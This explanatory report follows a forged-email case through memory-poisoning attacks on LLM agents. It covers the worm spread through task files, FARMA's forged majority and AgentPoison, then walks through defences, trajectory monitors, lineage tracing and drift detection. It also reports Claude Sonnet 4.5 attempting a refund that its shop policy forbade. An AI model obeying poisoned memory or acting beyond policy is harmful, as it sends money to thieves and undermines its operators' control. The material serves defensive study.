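When the forged email arrives, the mail software can record that it came from outside the company. A provenance label stores this fact with the note, along with the session that wrote the note and anyone who approved it. *MemLineage* (2026) also signs each label cryptographically and records which earlier entries the agent used to write a new one. The signature reveals whether someone has changed "outside email" to "approved by finance", but not whether the account number is right.

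A label has no effect until some rule uses it. One such rule is quarantine, where the software keeps notes from outside sources in a separate store and doesn't load them when the agent makes payments. Each note stays there until a person, or a check outside the model, confirms it.

A confirmation has to be specific. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, a user who said "yes" to hearing more about Einstein also caused Gemini to save a false memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes PerMIT, a system in which each confirmation covers one exact value and one tool. With a similar system, the payment agent would show the bookkeeper the new account number and ask whether it may use that number to pay this supplier. She would still have to phone the supplier to check the number, because it would match the forged email it came from.

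The delay matters little in this case, because the company has 17 days to make the call before the invoice is due. The demand on staff attention is a bigger problem. Suppose the agent saves 200 notes a month and four of them concern bank details. A bookkeeper can check four properly, but if she has to approve all 200, she will probably start approving them without checking. If staff wrongly approve one in ten false accounts, the chance of harm in the payment calculation falls from 0.36 to 0.036, because it is proportional to the chance that the false note gets into memory.

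In Gao and colleagues' tests, a combination of automatic checks stopped most of the dormant records with little loss of accuracy. An entry may also need a second check when other agents gain access to it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes MAPLE-Guard, which checks an entry again when it moves from one agent's private memory to a shared one, where another agent might use it for a different task.

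### A worm that spreads through agents' files

A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) made one out of ordinary text and tested it on three open-source agent frameworks. They withhold the frameworks' names while the maintainers work on fixes. Their attacker could only post a message in a channel or put text in a document that an agent would read.

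The worm uses a file of pending tasks that the software loads at regular intervals so that the agent can look for work. The agent reads the attacker's message and copies the instructions, or a paraphrase of them, into this file. At the next interval, the software loads the file into the prompt without any action by the attacker. The agent follows the instructions and posts a message in a shared channel. Another agent reads the message and writes it into its own task file, and the cycle repeats.

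Agents often summarise what they pass on, which could remove the instructions. Zha and Wang searched for wording that survived by having one model propose texts, a second summarise them as an agent might, and a third judge what was left. They report that this helped but give no figures.

#### Finding the exposed files automatically

Zha and Wang also wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for files that could carry an attack. It maps how the functions call one another and how data moves between them, then follows the data from each place where the framework reads a file to each place where it assembles a prompt. The program ranks the files on these paths mainly by where their text appears in the prompt, and also by whether they load automatically, whether their text enters the prompt word for word, and how many agents share them.

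It found 31 carriers across the three frameworks (11, 12 and 8). Of these, 26 fed the user's part of the prompt and 5 fed the system instructions. A company with access to its agent's source code could use the same method to complete its own list of stores.

Agents followed planted text more often when it appeared in the user's part of the prompt than in the system part. This is surprising, since developers train models to give system instructions more weight. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat the user's part as a direct command and pay more attention to text near the end of the prompt. But they describe the two rates only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

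#### What the worm did

The worm completed its cycle in all three frameworks. It spread through chains of three agents, including a chain that crossed from one framework to another. In one test, an infected agent with few permissions got a more powerful agent to carry out the attacker's commands. In another, an infected agent sent out its own instructions and files.

Zha and Wang report 100% success with both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they don't report the number of attempts. Their experiments show that such a worm is possible, while the much larger AgentWorm trials are better evidence of how often one might work. Results from two small models are also limited evidence for the paper's suggestion that the weakness lies mainly in the agents' architecture rather than in particular models.

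Removing permission to send messages stopped the worm from spreading but left it in the first agent's files. When only file writing was removed, the worm spread but did not persist. Removing both permissions stopped it, but also stopped the agent from doing its normal work.

#### Separating candidate memory from trusted memory

The proposed defence, called RTW-A, starts from the order of events in the attack:

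*W*(*f*) ≺ *R*(*f*) ≺ *A*

Here *W* writes outside text to a file *f*, *R* puts that file into a prompt, *A* is a high-risk action such as running a command or messaging another agent, and ≺ means "comes before". Blocking any one of these steps stops the attack, so for each kind of store the defence blocks the step that seems least disruptive to block.

| Source of the text | Step the defence blocks | What the agent can still do |
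|---|---|---|
| Identity and policy files | Writing | Read them; administrators update them separately |
| Ordinary working files | Loading outside text into a prompt while the agent has high-risk permissions | Write files, and have a local program check them and return a short result |
| Long-term memory | Moving a note into trusted memory | Save any note as a candidate |
| Emails, web pages and messages | High-risk actions after reading | Summarise, classify and analyse |

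For long-term memory, the agent writes its notes to a candidate store that the software never loads automatically. A note moves to trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from a permitted source, applies to a permitted set of tasks or users, claims no more than a set level of authority, and expires within a set time. The model cannot approve notes itself.

Trusted memory is "typed", so each entry has fixed fields and each field accepts one kind of value. An instruction to skip the phone call when paying a supplier would be rejected because there is no field for it. But the thief's account number would fit in a field for account numbers. To stop the payment fraud, the company has to use the condition on sources, for example by accepting a new account only from a bookkeeper who has phoned the supplier.

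Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of the three frameworks. They write that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and that the agents continued their normal work, but they do not say how many attacks or normal tasks they ran. They have also withheld their measurements of delay.

Under this defence, once the payment agent reads anything from outside, it needs approval for high-risk actions until the software erases its context or an external check approves the text. The paper's list of high-risk actions includes network tools and messages to outside systems, though not payments themselves. Since the agent reads a supplier's invoice before every payment, a person might have to approve them all. The alternative is a separate program that extracts the amount from the invoice and compares it with the purchase order.

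Zha and Wang also prove that, under certain assumptions, no attacker's text can complete the three steps. They assume that the software intercepts every relevant read and action, that labels survive between sessions and stay with renamed files, and that the model cannot clear a label. The guarantee covers only text that still carries its label, so it would no longer apply if someone mistakenly approved the thief's account number. They acknowledge that the defence needs a central program controlling the agent, and that fixed fields can hold less than free-form notes.

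### When the agent retrieves the note

A check at retrieval can compare a stored note with the agent's other records. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning each record leads to, because a harmful record may look normal by itself.

Suppose that on 18 March the payment agent retrieves four records about the supplier: three past payments to the old account, and the false note. For each record, the model writes out what it would do if it relied on that record, then reduces this to a short chain of linked facts. Three chains end with a payment to the old account and one with a payment to the new one. A judge model writes a consensus plan, compares each chain with it, and drops the record whose chain conflicts with the plan. The system saves the rejected chain as a "lesson". Before a later action, it searches for lessons that resemble the agent's plan and, if it finds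 any, has the agent revise the plan.

Wei and colleagues tested this defence against AgentPoison, which puts malicious records directly into memory. The table shows the results for a health-record agent with two models and two retrieval systems, DPR and REALM.

| Model and retrieval system | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success end to end | Accuracy on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2% | 100% → 36% | 83% → 71% |
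| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 2% | 100% → 36% | 63% → 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2% | 100% → 13% | 77% → 75% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6% | 49% → 39% |

In these tests, the defence cut end-to-end attack success by between 64% and 94%. The reduction of over 95% in the paper's abstract applies to attack success at retrieval. The success rate of MINJA, the attack that uses only ordinary questions, fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

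The extra reasoning more than doubles the text the model processes on the health-record tasks, from about 3,600 tokens to 7,800. It lowers accuracy by between almost nothing and 12 percentage points.

Retrieving more records made the defence stronger. In one setup, attacks succeeded 42% of the time with two records and 4% with eight. Extra records help the defence only if most of them are benign, and Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction are malicious. In Sunil and colleagues' tests, retrieving more records helped the attacker, but many of the records were malicious and the agent lacked this defence.

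#### When agreement misleads

A note can agree with past records and still be false. If the supplier really has changed banks, the system will discard the correct note because it conflicts with those records, and the company will then pay an account that may be closed.

A new supplier causes a different problem, because its bank details may be the only record the agent has. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, adapted A-MemGuard for its tests and found that the comparison is undefined for a single record. Its version then skips the check and does not count the record as safe. A company would have to decide whether its agent should pay or wait, and waiting is safer for a first payment.

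An attacker can also forge the majority of the records. FARMA, an attack described in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), defeats A-MemGuard by filling the memory with forged entries that agree with one another. In the payment case, three false notes among four retrieved records would be enough. If each forged email has the invented 0.6 chance of leaving a note, and the agent doesn't merge duplicates, five emails have about a 0.68 chance of leaving at least three notes. The system would then reject the genuine account and save it as a lesson in what to avoid.

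In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for such coordination in the entries' metadata, which is information about the entries rather than their text. Five notes from one unfamiliar sender in an afternoon would stand out, but a patient thief could spread them over several months and use several addresses to avoid notice. Provenance labels would also help, because the software could count three notes from the same source as one vote.

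### When the note leads to a payment

The last check comes when the agent asks to send money. In information-flow control, an old security technique, software labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything derived from it, and checks the labels before an action. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply it to agents.

CaMeL, a defence from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses two models. The first is given the user's request but not the emails or documents, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The second, which has no tools, extracts values such as dates and amounts from the outside text. The software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in an email can't add a step, because the model that writes the program never reads the email.

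FIDES, from Microsoft, labels data by how trusted it is and who may see it. It can put untrusted text in a variable that the planning model doesn't read, and it checks the labels against fixed rules before the agent uses a tool.

Fixing the steps in advance does not stop the payment fraud, because the correct program already looks up the supplier's account and pays it, so the thief only has to supply the account number. The labels can stop it if the policy requires every account number in a payment to come from a source that staff have confirmed.

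#### Why the label must stay with the note

By 18 March, the session that read the email has ended. If the memory contains only text, the software has no label to check and may treat the note as trusted because the agent wrote it.

| Step | Text | Label saved with the text | Label lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | "Our bank details have changed" | Outside, unconfirmed | Outside, unconfirmed |
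| Agent saves a note | "The supplier's bank details have changed" | Outside, unconfirmed | Agent's own note |
| Agent summarises its notes | "Pay the supplier at the new account" | Outside, unconfirmed | Agent's own summary |
| Agent asks to pay | The new account number | The policy blocks the payment | The payment goes through |

*MemLineage* calls the result a laundered entry. The summary is genuine model output and can be identical to an innocent one, so a filter that reads only the text cannot tell them apart.

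The usual rule is to give new text the label of its least trusted source. If ℓ measures trust and the agent draws on *n* pieces of text, then

ℓ(new text) = min(ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ)

This avoids a problem in the framework by Siu and colleagues, which distinguishes the source of each input from the question of which input contained the instruction that the agent followed. Labels record the source, but identifying the input that contained the instruction would require tracing influence through the model, so the rule treats every input as having affected the result. Zha and Wang make the same assumption.

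The software labels too many summaries untrusted, because a single outside note is enough to make a whole summary untrusted. If 2% of notes come from outside, a summary of 50 randomly chosen notes has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one outside note. Most summaries would then be untrusted, although nearly all of the notes are fine. Saving a separate label for each fact would reduce the problem, but the software would have to keep the facts separate when it rewrites them.

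#### Rules about the order of actions

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules that depend on what happened earlier, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Agent-C records the agent's tool calls and their results. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C translates the rules and the record into logical formulas, and a solver program determines whether the call would break a rule. If it would, the model has to produce a different call.

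For the payment agent, a useful rule would be that it may not pay an account that has changed since the last independent confirmation. The agent may pay account *a* of supplier *s* only if

confirmed(*s*, *a*) > changed(*s*)

Here "changed" is the time of the last change to the supplier's account, and "confirmed" is the last time staff checked that exact account by phone. On 18 March nobody has confirmed the thief's account, so the software refuses the payment. The agent must not be able to edit either value.

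In one test close to this case, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account, although the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions and still attempted the refund. With Agent-C, it refused and transferred the customer to a person.

Kamath and colleagues used 165 ordinary customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and 34 in which the customer wanted something forbidden. GPT-5's average rate of following the rules across all 199 tasks rose from 83.7% to 100%.

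| GPT-5 tasks | Followed the rules | Completed the task within the rules | Did the intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% | Not applicable |
| Airline, ordinary | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% | Not applicable |
| Shop, hostile | 71% → 100% | Not applicable | 4% → 0% |
| Airline, hostile | 78% → 100% | Not applicable | 2% → 0% |

The 100% is not very surprising, because Agent-C blocks any call that breaks the rules and the test measures whether the agent followed those rules. The other columns are more informative. Task completion rose slightly, so the rules didn't make the agent less useful. GPT-5's harm rates were already low without Agent-C, at three runs out of 102. Claude Sonnet 4.5's harm rate on the hostile shop tasks fell from 29% to zero with Agent-C.

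With Qwen3-32B, an open model, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds. That delay would annoy a customer waiting for an answer but would hardly matter for an invoice due the same day.

Agent-C's record starts empty in each run. A rule requiring a phone call earlier in the record would therefore miss a call made on 5 March, and the agent would have to ask for another. The payment rule avoids this by reading the two dates from the company's system, which Agent-C can do. But Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes such data while the agent works. If a bookkeeper or a second agent can edit the supplier's details at the same time, the payment system should check them again as it sends the money.

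#### What a written rule leaves out

Following the rules perfectly protects the company only against the attacks they cover. The payment rule would not stop an invoice for goods that never arrived, or one from the right supplier for twice the amount owed.

A patient thief could also attack the confirmation step. Suppose the email of 1 March gives a new phone number for the supplier and doesn't mention its bank account. The agent updates the contact details, which no rule forbids. In April a second email announces a new bank account, and the bookkeeper follows the procedure and calls the number on file. The thief answers and confirms the account, and the agent pays it. To prevent this, the company has to protect the phone number as carefully as the account number, starting before the first email arrives.

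## Monitoring that connects events across sessions

Someone could notice the two-email fraud only by looking at both sessions together, because the phone number the bookkeeper called in April came from the unconfirmed email of 1 March.

### Judging a whole trajectory

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, memory reads and writes, and actions. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated trajectories of attacks on agents with memory. They studied chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In an article on the technology site Stuff, the colleague writes that slow-drift and backdoor attacks could go undetected by checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

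Some attacks also looked less worrying for a stage before they developed fully. A team that closes an alert because the agent seems to be behaving normally again may therefore close it too early.

The study is a reason to monitor more than one step, but the article gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how many more attacks a monitor would catch this way. The article also mentions only attack trajectories, and measuring false alarms requires harmless ones too.

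*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, does report error rates. Its small language models read a whole trajectory and label it unsafe if any step is unsafe, even when the agent ends by giving the user a harmless answer.

The laboratory trained AgentDoG on trajectories that other models had written. For each one, a planning model received a source of risk, a type of failure and a kind of harm, and designed a task around them. Other models then wrote the user's request, the agent's steps and the tools' replies. The test set, ATBench, was made the same way but with different tools. Its 500 trajectories average about nine turns, and half are unsafe. Four models labelled each trajectory, and people reviewed all 227 on which the models' labels differed and a fifth of the rest.

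The table shows the results for the version with the highest accuracy on ATBench, along with its results on two test sets from other researchers.

| Test set | Unsafe trajectories caught | Alerts that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 95.6% | 90.5% | 92.8% |
| R-Judge | 98.0% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| ASSE-Safety | 77.3% | 85.5% | 80.4% |

At these rates, AgentDoG missed 11 of the 250 unsafe trajectories in ATBench and wrongly flagged about 25 of the 250 safe ones. It missed almost a quarter of the unsafe trajectories in ASSE-Safety, so a company should not assume that the ATBench figures will hold for its own agent.

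Other versions of AgentDoG are meant to explain what went wrong. The best of them identified the source of the risk correctly 82.0% of the time, but the type of failure only 32.4%. Narayan and colleagues cite the 82.0% when they list AgentDoG among the defences against memory attacks. However, the agent's own memory is not among AgentDoG's eight categories for the source of a risk, so AgentDoG would have to classify the thief's note as something like misinformation from the environment.

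AgentDoG also has a method for finding the step that led to a particular action. Let *a* be the action and *T*ᵢ the trajectory up to and including step *i*. The score for step *i* is

Δᵢ = log P(*a* | *T*ᵢ) − log P(*a* | *T*ᵢ₋₁)

which measures how much more likely the action became when that step was added. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to paying the thief's account before it reads the note, and 0.9 afterwards. The note's score is then ln(0.9 / 0.001), or about 6.8, far above that of a step that changed nothing. In one of the laboratory's three worked cases, the method picked out an instruction hidden in a job applicant's résumé. Three cases are too few to give an error rate. The probabilities also came from AgentDoG's own model, which may not respond to a note as the agent did.

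Neither study reports a test across real sessions. The Calgary trajectories were simulated, and each AgentDoG trajectory is a single run. Its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), also evaluates an agent's whole execution trajectory. If the company gave AgentDoG the log for 18 March, it could at best trace the payment to the note, because the email isn't in that log. Giving it every log since 1 March might mean thousands of steps, but its test trajectories averaged nine turns. The company needs a way to pick out the few earlier events that matter.

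### The event record

The payment agent's software can connect events across sessions by keeping a short record for every entry written to persistent state. The record needs the entry's identifier, its source, the session that wrote it, the sessions that later read it, and any action that resulted. The provenance label already covers the source, and the other fields make it possible to follow the entry afterwards.

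Suppose the supplier calls on 1 April to ask for its money. By then, the records might look like this.

| Entry | Source | Written by | Later readers | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email M1 | An outside address | The mail server, 1 March | Session of 1 March | None |
| Note N1, new bank details | M1 | Session of 1 March | Sessions of 8 and 18 March | Payment P1 |
| List N2, all suppliers' accounts | N1 and 40 other notes | Session of 8 March | Session of 25 March | None so far |
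| Payment record N3 | P1 | Session of 18 March | Session of 25 March | None so far |

The software has to write these records itself and store them where the agent cannot change them. If the model reported its own sources, it could omit the source of the attack in a poisoned session.

Each time the agent rewrites a note, the new version needs its own identifier and a link to the old one. *MemoryDojo* distinguishes two ways poison can stay in a memory. It can persist, when the original entry is still there and the agent retrieves it, or propagate, when a later session writes the poison into a new entry or a previously harmless one. If a rewritten note kept its old identifier, an investigator might conclude from the note's original date that it was older than the attack.

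The software must also record the notes that it loads automatically. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that logs of tool calls alone could distinguish attacks through memory from prompt injections that bypass it. But some agents receive their notes at the start of a session without calling a tool, so a log of tool calls would not show the notes being loaded. In the payment case, the sequence of calls would not reveal the fraud anyway, because the agent also looks up the supplier before every genuine payment. The sequence would be more useful for working out how an attack happened once the company knows there was one.

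### Tracing a payment back to an email

The records join up into a lineage graph, with an arrow from each item to whatever a session produced after reading it. The path that matters here is

M1 → session of 1 March → N1 → session of 18 March → P1

On 1 April, an investigator follows these arrows backwards:

1. The bank statement shows that payment P1 went to an account the supplier doesn't recognise.
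2. The record for P1 leads to the session of 18 March and to everything in its prompt, including the invoice and several notes.
3. A search for the account number finds it in N1.
4. The record for N1 leads to the session of 1 March and to email M1.
5. The headers of M1 show that it came from an address one letter different from the supplier's.

This could take a few minutes, mostly because the thief's account number is easy to search for. The arrows show only that a session had an item in its prompt, and most of those items will have nothing to do with the payment. If every session reads 20 items, each written by a different session, going back three sessions gives 20³, or 8,000, possible sources. Security engineers who trace break-ins through ordinary computer systems have the same problem, which they call dependency explosion.

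A false preference is harder to trace than an account number because the agent may have reworded it. *MemoryDojo* uses a judge model to sort traces of a payload in memory into exact copies, transformed versions that keep the important meaning, and fragments that keep only part of it. An investigator could search for all three, though the judge will sometimes be wrong about the last two.

Another way to narrow the search is to repeat the session without one of the items and see whether the action changes, as Gao and colleagues did with their planted records. Testing each of 20 items this way takes 20 further runs. Testing every pair as well takes another 190, and may be necessary if the attacker spread the payload over several notes. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites an attack of this kind, MemCollusion, which combines harmless-looking fragments into something harmful.

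*DriftGuard* aims to estimate how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour, in time to stop an action. *MemAudit* (2026) combines causal attribution after the event with a search for structural anomalies in the memory. For either kind of test, the company needs a copy of the agent that can't send real money. A replay weeks later also needs the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

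A company can also run a backward trace before it pays. In the two-email fraud, tracing the supplier's phone number leads to an outside email that nobody confirmed. The payment system can then hold the payment until someone finds the supplier's number in an older contract.

### Checking old entries again

When the agent saves N1 on 1 March, a scanner can check it only against signs of attack known by that date. Suppose that on 9 March the company's bank circulates a list of accounts used in fraud, including the thief's. A scan of only new notes would miss N1, which is already eight days old. If the company checks everything in the agent's memory against the new list, it finds N1 on 10 March and keeps its money.

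Scanning again may catch a record that looked harmless when the agent saved it, because the company can now check for things it has learned since then, such as an account number, a web address, or the wording of a prompt that another company has published.

The scan should cover the original emails and documents as well as the notes, because an agent that summarises an email may leave out the sender's address, which might be the only part of the email on the list. If the scan finds the email, the graph leads to every note that came from it.

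In the payment calculation, suppose that useful news about a payload arrives after 20 days on average, and that the company scans its memory every night. Scanning then removes bad notes at a rate of 0.05 a day, and the chance of harm falls from 0.36 to 0.6 × 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.0231 + 0.05), or about 0.19. However, someone else usually has to suffer or notice the attack before there is any news, so none would arrive if the thief opened an account to rob only this company.

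Each new rule also produces false alarms across the whole store. A rule that wrongly matches one note in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms on its first night in a store of a million notes. A list of exact account numbers should produce far fewer than a search for suspicious phrases.

### Recovering from a poisoned entry

Once the investigator has found the email, the company should pause the agent and its scheduled jobs so that they don't write anything new during the cleanup. The investigator then follows the graph forwards from M1 to the note N1, the list N2, the payment P1, the payment record N3, and anything the agent wrote in the session of 25 March after reading N2 and N3. In *MemoryDojo*'s terms, deleting only N1 would end that note's persistence but leave the copy that had propagated to N2, where the agent could find the thief's account next month.

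Restoring the backup from the night before the payment doesn't remove the note, which had been in memory since 1 March. The latest clean backup is from 28 February. If the company keeps nightly backups for 30 days, the oldest one left on 1 April is from 2 March, so all of them contain the note.

Restoring the February backup, if it still exists, also discards a month of accurate notes. The company can then put back the notes that don't trace back to the email in the graph, but this works only if the graph is complete. If some reads went unrecorded, it is safer to put back only notes that someone can check against another source, such as a contract or bank statement.

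The job grows the longer the false note stays in memory. As an illustration, suppose that one of the agent's 1,000 notes is false and that each new note draws on five existing ones, chosen at random. While affected notes are rare, the expected number after the store has grown to *n* notes is about

(*n* / 1,000)⁵

which comes to 32 by the time there are 2,000 notes. An agent that saves 200 notes a month would get there in five months. Most of the 32 probably wouldn't repeat the false claim, but someone would have to check them.

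Restoring the memory doesn't undo effects outside it. The company still has to contact the bank, mark P1 as fraudulent, warn anyone who received a report based on N2, and quarantine M1.

The company should then test the repair by disconnecting the payment tool, giving the restored agent the invoice of 18 March again, and checking which account it proposes to pay. Many laboratory studies of memory poisoning end when the attack succeeds. *MemSecBench* (2026) also covers the repair, so researchers could use it to compare how well memory systems recover.

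### How long the log has to last

All of this depends on the company still having the records from 1 March. Under the invented rates from the payment calculation, about 17% of the harm occurs more than 30 days after the agent stores the note. In those cases, a company that keeps logs for only 30 days would have lost the record of the agent storing the note by the day of the payment.

The company usually finds out later than that. If it keeps its log for *L* days and learns of the harm *d* days after it happens, then the share of cases in which the origin has disappeared is

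e^(−0.0581(*L* − *d*))

where 0.0581 is the combined daily rate of use and removal from that calculation, as long as *L* is at least *d*. The table uses a lag of two weeks, as in the payment example, and one of 44 days, the lower estimate for OpenAI's lag in the Medicare case.

| Log kept for | Harm noticed at once | Noticed after 14 days | Noticed after 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17% | 39% | 100% |
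| 90 days | 0.5% | 1% | 7% |
| 180 days | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

These figures assume that the rates stay constant and that the attacker doesn't choose the delay. A period of 180 days would be too short for an invoice that arrives once a year. A better rule than any fixed number of days is to keep an entry's origin record for as long as the entry, or anything derived from it, is in use, and for some months afterward.

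Origin records are small. If each write and its later reads take 5 kB, 100,000 writes a day produce about 180 GB a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Full prompts need much more space because the software sends the whole conversation with every request. In a session of 50 model calls that each add 4 kB, saving every prompt in full takes 5.1 MB, while saving only the new text from each call takes 200 kB.

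The greater problem is privacy. A full log of the payment agent would contain suppliers' emails, bank details, perhaps passwords, and a detailed record of what the company's staff asked it to do. Anyone who broke into the log would get all of this in one place. European Union law also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and lets customers ask for it to be erased.

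A company can limit the damage by deleting the full text after, say, 90 days and keeping the identifiers, dates, links and a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry. The graph would still lead back to an email of 1 March, and the company could check a surviving copy of the email against the fingerprint. An ordinary fingerprint gives little protection to something as short as an eight-digit account number, because a computer can quickly try all 100 million possible values. The software should mix a secret key into the fingerprint and store the key elsewhere.

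Narayan and colleagues describe another approach, MemTrust, which encrypts memories and makes "forgotten" data permanently unreadable by cryptographic means. With either method, the company can no longer rescan the old text when it learns of a new kind of attack. It might therefore keep text from outside the company, where an attack is most likely to start, for longer than its staff's own requests.

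### Why most alerts would be false

A monitor that checks every write has to deal with the fact that almost all writes are harmless. If *π* is the share of entries that are poisoned, *d* the share of those that the monitor detects, and *f* the share of harmless entries that it flags by mistake, then the share of alerts that are real is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

In the second illustration, a large service's agents write 100,000 entries a day, five of which are poisoned. The monitor detects 90% of poisoned entries and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of these entries, 500 come from outside sources and later influence a consequential action, such as a payment. Three of those 500 are poisoned. The service can check every entry, or only the 500 when an agent is about to act on them.

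| What the monitor checks | Entries a day | Poisoned | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every write | 100,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 1,000 | Under 0.5% |
| Outside-sourced entries that reach a consequential action | 500 | 3 | 2.7 | 5 | About 35% |

At five minutes per alert, the first method would take about 84 hours of staff time a day and the second about 40 minutes, using the same detector. To reach 35% by checking every write, the service would need a detector that wrongly flagged only about one in 12,000 harmless entries.

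The second method raises the alert later, which for the payment agent would be on 18 March, just before the payment and after 17 days without a warning. This is early enough only if the software holds the payment until someone reviews the alert. The monitor also never checks the other two poisoned entries, which stay in memory and could influence an action on another day. A service can run both checks and use the first only to label entries and set priorities, without alerting a person each time.

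Five attacks a day may be too many to assume, since the expert O'Flaherty interviewed thought mainly researchers were using the technique. If there were one attack every six days instead, the share of the second method's alerts that are real would fall from 35% to about 2%. Staff who find one real case in every fifty or sixty alerts may well stop checking carefully.

The same correction applies to AgentDoG's results. Nine in ten of its alerts on ATBench were correct, but half of the benchmark's trajectories were unsafe. If only one in 1,000 were unsafe in ordinary use and AgentDoG's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag nine or ten trajectories out of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Fewer than 1% of its alerts would then be correct.

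### Detecting slow drift

The lineage graph helps little against drift, which may have no single entry to trace. A company can instead measure something about the agent's behaviour every day and test whether it has changed. For the payment agent, this might be the share of invoices it pays without asking anyone. Suppose the share is normally 90%, with a day-to-day standard deviation of two percentage points, and then drifts up by half a standard deviation to 91% and stays there.

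A simple alarm goes off when one day's figure is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means above 96%. After the drift, each day has a 0.62% chance of exceeding that threshold, so the alarm takes about 161 days on average to go off.

A cumulative-sum test adds up small differences instead of waiting for a large one. Let *z*ₜ be the number of standard deviations by which day *t* is above normal. Starting from *S*₀ = 0, the company calculates each day

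*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is subtracted every day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. With *k* = 0.25 and a drift of 0.5, the sum rises by an average of 0.25 a day, and would reach a threshold of 8 in roughly 32 days. A more accurate estimate comes from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. If the drift is *δ*, then with *D* = *δ* − *k* and *b* = *h* + 1.166, the average number of days until an alarm is

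(e^(−2*Db*) + 2*Db* − 1) / (2*D*²)

For a drift of 0.5, this gives about 29 days. The third illustration compares the two alarms for several sizes of drift.

| Drift, in standard deviations | Cumulative-sum test | Three-sigma alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 740 days | 740 days |
| 0.25 | 84 days | 336 days |
| 0.5 | 29 days | 161 days |
| 1 | 11 days | 44 days |
| 4 | 2 days | 1 day |

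Both methods raise a false alarm about once in 740 days (first row), so the comparison is fair. The cumulative-sum test detects small changes much sooner but a large jump slightly later, so a company might run both and accept twice as many false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the daily figures are independent and normally distributed, that the company knows their true average and spread, and that the drift starts all at once and then stays constant. Real invoicing is busier at the end of the month, which makes neighbouring days alike and would cause more false alarms. The company should allow for such patterns before it calculates *z*ₜ, and it should keep the baseline fixed, because a baseline recalculated every week will gradually absorb the drift. If the company tracks 20 measures instead of one, it can expect a false alarm about every 37 days.

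An alarm can have a harmless cause. For example, a new supplier with simple invoices could raise the share that the agent pays without asking. To look for the cause, an investigator can use the last day on which the sum was zero as an estimate of when the change began. If that day was 3 May, the investigator can start with the entries that the agent wrote or first used around then, and compare the agent's decisions on a fixed set of test invoices with those of a copy restored from April.
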